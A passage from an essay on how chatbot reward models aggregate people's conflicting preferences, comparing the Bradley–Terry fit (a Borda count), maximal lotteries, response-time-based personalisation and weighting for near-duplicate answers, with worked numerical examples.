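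A chatbot could satisfy every user if it could identify which ones want A and which want B. Sun and colleagues try to infer a new person's reward from a few of her comparisons, without retraining the model. Their model averages her past choices and applies a fixed multiplication to the result. They prove that with labels alone, its estimates remain wrong for some people no matter how many comparisons it receives.

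For example, suppose responses differ in one feature, and count +1 when a person chooses the response that has it and −1 when she doesn't. Someone who chooses it 75% of the time has an average of 0.5 and a reward gap of 1.1, so multiplying the average by 2.2 gives the correct gap. Someone who chooses it 90% of the time has an average of 0.8. Multiplying that by 2.2 gives a gap of 1.8, which predicts that she chooses it 85% of the time instead of 90%.

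This error comes from the fixed multiplication in Sun and colleagues' simplified model, though they present it as a limit on what binary labels can show. Assuming the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of 90% give the correct gap of 2.2. Sun and colleagues also report that adding response times removes the error, with substantial gains on simulated and real choices. In a drift-diffusion model, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the gap, so a fixed multiplier is enough to recover it.

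Halpern and colleagues warn that personalizing can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. On the error reading, a reward fitted to one person also captures the mistakes she makes repeatedly, such as trusting any answer with tidy formatting.

### Choosing the aggregation rule openly

A chatbot that serves everybody needs some rule for combining their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors leads the chatbot to optimize "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". With the Bradley–Terry loss, that rule is the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that this may partly explain why chatbots' answers can feel like a "safe average", an effect usually attributed to safety training.

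*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a different rule, the maximal lottery. It assigns probabilities to the responses so that, against any rival assignment, its draws win at least half the votes on average. Suppose three of five people rank the colors blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. The Borda count picks red, which has seven pairwise wins to blue's six, although a majority put blue first. The maximal lottery always picks blue, because a majority prefers blue to each of the other colors. For the hiring committee's cycle, it gives each candidate a one-third chance.

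For a 60–40 pair, a maximal lottery always answers A, so it does not represent the minority, and it gives the same answer a developer would choose on the error reading. Its advantage is that it follows majorities where the Borda count may not. Halpern and colleagues also report that, with one anonymous comparison per annotator, it has the best possible worst-case guarantee against losing average value. Nash learning from human feedback approximates the same rule by training a chatbot to beat its rivals in people's comparisons, without fitting scores first.

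The outcome shouldn't depend on how many wordings of an answer the chatbot produced, under any rule. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit violates this requirement and that a weighted fit meets it. They place the responses in a space where similar texts lie close together, and weight each response by the share of the space that lies nearest to it. In the earlier example, A overtook B when the chatbot gave A in four wordings. If A, B and C each cover a third of the space, the four wordings of A split A's third, and B ranks first again. In a case study on one prompt, with language models as the annotators, adding near-copies changed the standard scores much more than the weighted ones.

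The weights still affect which answer wins. In that example, A scores higher than C whenever C's share is below one-fifth, so a developer whose map of the space gives C a region that small would train the chatbot to answer A. Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can.

### When a useful approximation is enough

Many developers would reply that they never claimed to have found anyone's true reward. They would call the Bradley–Terry formula, as Lambert does, a useful approximation that often works well. This defense is strong where annotators largely agree, because both readings then favor the same response, and Halpern and colleagues count such tasks among the method's successes. It is also strong for prediction, since scores predicted the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing studied almost as well as each pair's own vote share did.

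But a small error in the predicted shares can reverse a close ranking, and when people disagree, the loss of the formula also determines whose preference prevails. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding that seems to answer this worry. If a single person labels each pair, the standard method respects majorities and puts first any response that beats all the others, because that response has the most wins and so gets the highest score.

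With one label per pair, however, a single annotator decides each comparison. Suppose again that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and that a different annotator labels each pair. A wins both its comparisons $0.6 \times 0.6$, or 36%, of the time. B wins both of its own 40% of the time, because everyone prefers it to C. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and the three scores are equal. So the reward model puts B first more often than A, although A would win a full vote against either rival.
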